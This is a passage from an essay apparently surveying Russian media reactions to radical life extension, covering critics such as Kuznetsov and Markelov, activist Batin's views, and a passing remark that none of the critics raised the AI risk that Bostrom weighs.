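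Igor Kuznetsov, a sociologist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, objected that much longer lives could lead to the collapse of society, the loss of values and the degradation of every individual, until humans disappeared as a species. The article does not explain how one step would lead to the next. His objection is a good example of the attitude that Batin calls the "Great Wall of Death", by which he means that human culture has grown up around accepting mortality.

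Roman Markelov's *Журналист Маркелов - о том, что скрывается за идеями о бессмертии* (2026), published that July in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, was just as hostile. Markelov wrote that medicine had not got beyond laboratory experiments and that uploading a mind would give people only a "pirate copy" of a long and happy life. Both routes seemed to him dead ends. In his headline, he complains that people mostly see life without death as a chance to consume forever. Batin might have some sympathy with that point, since he has argued that people cannot achieve immortality under capitalism and wants research that doesn't have to make a profit.

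In 2021 Batin said that Russians were very much in favour of physical immortality, and supported this by guessing that 30% of the participants at a big European conference on ageing would be Russian speakers. People who attend such conferences are hardly typical, and a few articles are no better a measure of public opinion. But none of the critics quoted by Vesti or writing in Rossiyskaya Gazeta objected that the AI itself might be dangerous, the risk that Bostrom weighs against longer life. Life.ru had covered that danger in its report on Soares, less than a month before its Bostrom story.
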